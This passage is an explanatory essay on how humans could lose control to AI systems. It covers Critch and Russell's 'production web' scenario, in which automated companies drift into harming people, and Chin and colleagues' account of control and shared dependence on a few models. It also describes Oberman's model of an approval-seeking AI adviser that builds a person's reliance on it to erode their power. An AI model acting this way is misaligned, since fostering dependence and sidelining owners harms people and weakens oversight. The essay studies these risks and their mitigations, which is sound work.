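Suppose two parties share 100. Each can commit to demanding 60 or stay flexible. If both are flexible, they get 50 each. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both commit, the talks fail and neither gets anything. In one equilibrium, each commits 20 per cent of the time, so the talks fail 4 per cent of the time. If the parties can instead commit to demanding 90, each does so 80 per cent of the time, and the talks fail 64 per cent of the time. Each party's average payoff falls from 48 to 18.

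More capable systems could just as well find ways to make binding agreements before anyone commits to a demand. The theory allows both outcomes, so the question is largely empirical. Tests in which AI systems bargain for different principals would address it more directly than tests in which agents share a goal.

#### The production web

A similar disagreement concerns a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. In it, automated companies trade mainly with one another because this is faster. They gradually form a "production web" that no longer needs people as workers or customers and eventually harms them.

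Critics ask when a loyal AI manager would act against its owners. If food became scarce, loyal managers should work as hard to secure food as to build factories. They should at least explain the danger to the board.

Defenders reply that the board may have told the manager to act too quickly for such conversations because rival companies were moving that fast. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. In the defenders' view, the AI managers follow their instructions, and the failure is that the boards can't reach an agreement. The critics answer that loyal managers would help negotiate that agreement, and that protecting people would take only a small part of the companies' resources.

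Much depends on how large an advantage a careless company gains. If a careful company grows by 10 per cent a year, a careless rival that starts at the same size and grows by 11 per cent will be only 9 per cent larger after ten years. A rival that grows by 50 per cent a year will be 22 times as large, and the careful companies may no longer be able to restrain it.

Critics often treat a system as either aligned or not, while defenders treat alignment as a matter of degree. Suppose an automated company makes 10,000 decisions, each of which preserves 99.99 per cent of what its owners care about. If the losses multiply and nobody corrects them, only about 37 per cent remains. Small errors matter much less if the owners can see the results and correct the company's course, as feedback does in the simplest control problems. A board that gives up regular reports to save time therefore loses its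 main protection against small errors.

### Control by groups and by humanity

Even if principals reached an agreement, they would still need some way to choose a common goal. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They draw on control theory but consider its engineering definitions too narrow for social systems. In their account, whoever is in control must be able to do four things:

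- set goals and change them
- observe, decide and act in a working loop
- respond to the range of disturbances that may arise
- keep the goals of the different parts sufficiently consistent.

A company can fail at this even if many people have the power to intervene. Chin and colleagues describe a promotion that Starbucks ran in South Korea in May 2026, on the anniversary of the Gwangju massacre. Many people read its slogan, which a generative AI tool had suggested according to the company's investigation, as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. Seven people reportedly reviewed the campaign in four stages. Some signed without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The approvers had the authority to stop the campaign but lacked the information they needed to use it. Adding more approvers would not have helped if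 they had not seen the slogan either.

Humanity as a whole is harder to describe as a controller because, as Chin and colleagues point out, it has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its goals emerge from the actions of billions of people and their institutions. It can choose some goals together, through means such as the United Nations' development goals and international treaties. Chin and colleagues suggest that it may be an advantage that these processes are slow, because people have time to check that a new goal is good. That is reasonable for lasting goals but dangerous for fast trends, since a trend that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold during a year of negotiations.

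Several parties can lose control at the same time without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in late 2025. Suppose ten companies each have a 5 per cent chance of making a serious mistake on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten make one on the same day is about one in ten trillion. If all ten rely on the same model and its errors cause the mistakes, the chance is 5 per cent.

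### Advice that changes the principal

The translation into control theory treats each principal's wishes and judgement as given, but an AI adviser may affect both. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one person and an AI that can only give advice. In round t, the person follows the advice with probability εₜ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The probability then changes according to

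εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ),

where η measures how strongly the advice encourages reliance and δ how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a person who starts out ignoring the advice follows it 54 per cent of the time after ten rounds and eventually about two thirds of the time.

Oberman measures the person's power by the outcomes they can still guarantee no matter what the AI advises, assuming that their own decisions do not depend on the advice. If the AI can recommend anything the person could do, relying on it more never increases this power and can reduce it.

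An adviser that seeks approval may have a reason to encourage reliance. In Oberman's worked example, encouraging reliance does not benefit the adviser in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen, because the adviser gives something up to build reliance and needs enough later rounds to make up for it. Clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, and a firm cap on its influence limits how much power the person can lose. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed.

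An intent-aligned adviser would not encourage reliance for its own benefit, but people could still come to rely on it more because its advice is good. Oberman gives the example of a driver who gets reliable directions, stops checking them and a year later cannot find the way alone. Chin and colleagues report randomized trials in which people practised with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. They then solved 57 per cent of a set of fraction problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. A principal who loses skills this way is also less able to notice the AI's mistakes.

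Oberman's model has only one person, but the effect could be larger if many people rely on the same adviser. If 1,000 people make independent errors with variance 1, the average of their errors has a variance of 0.001. If each of them instead follows the same adviser half the time, and the adviser's errors also have variance 1, the variance of the average is about 0.25. Adding more people would hardly reduce it, because they would all share the adviser's errors.
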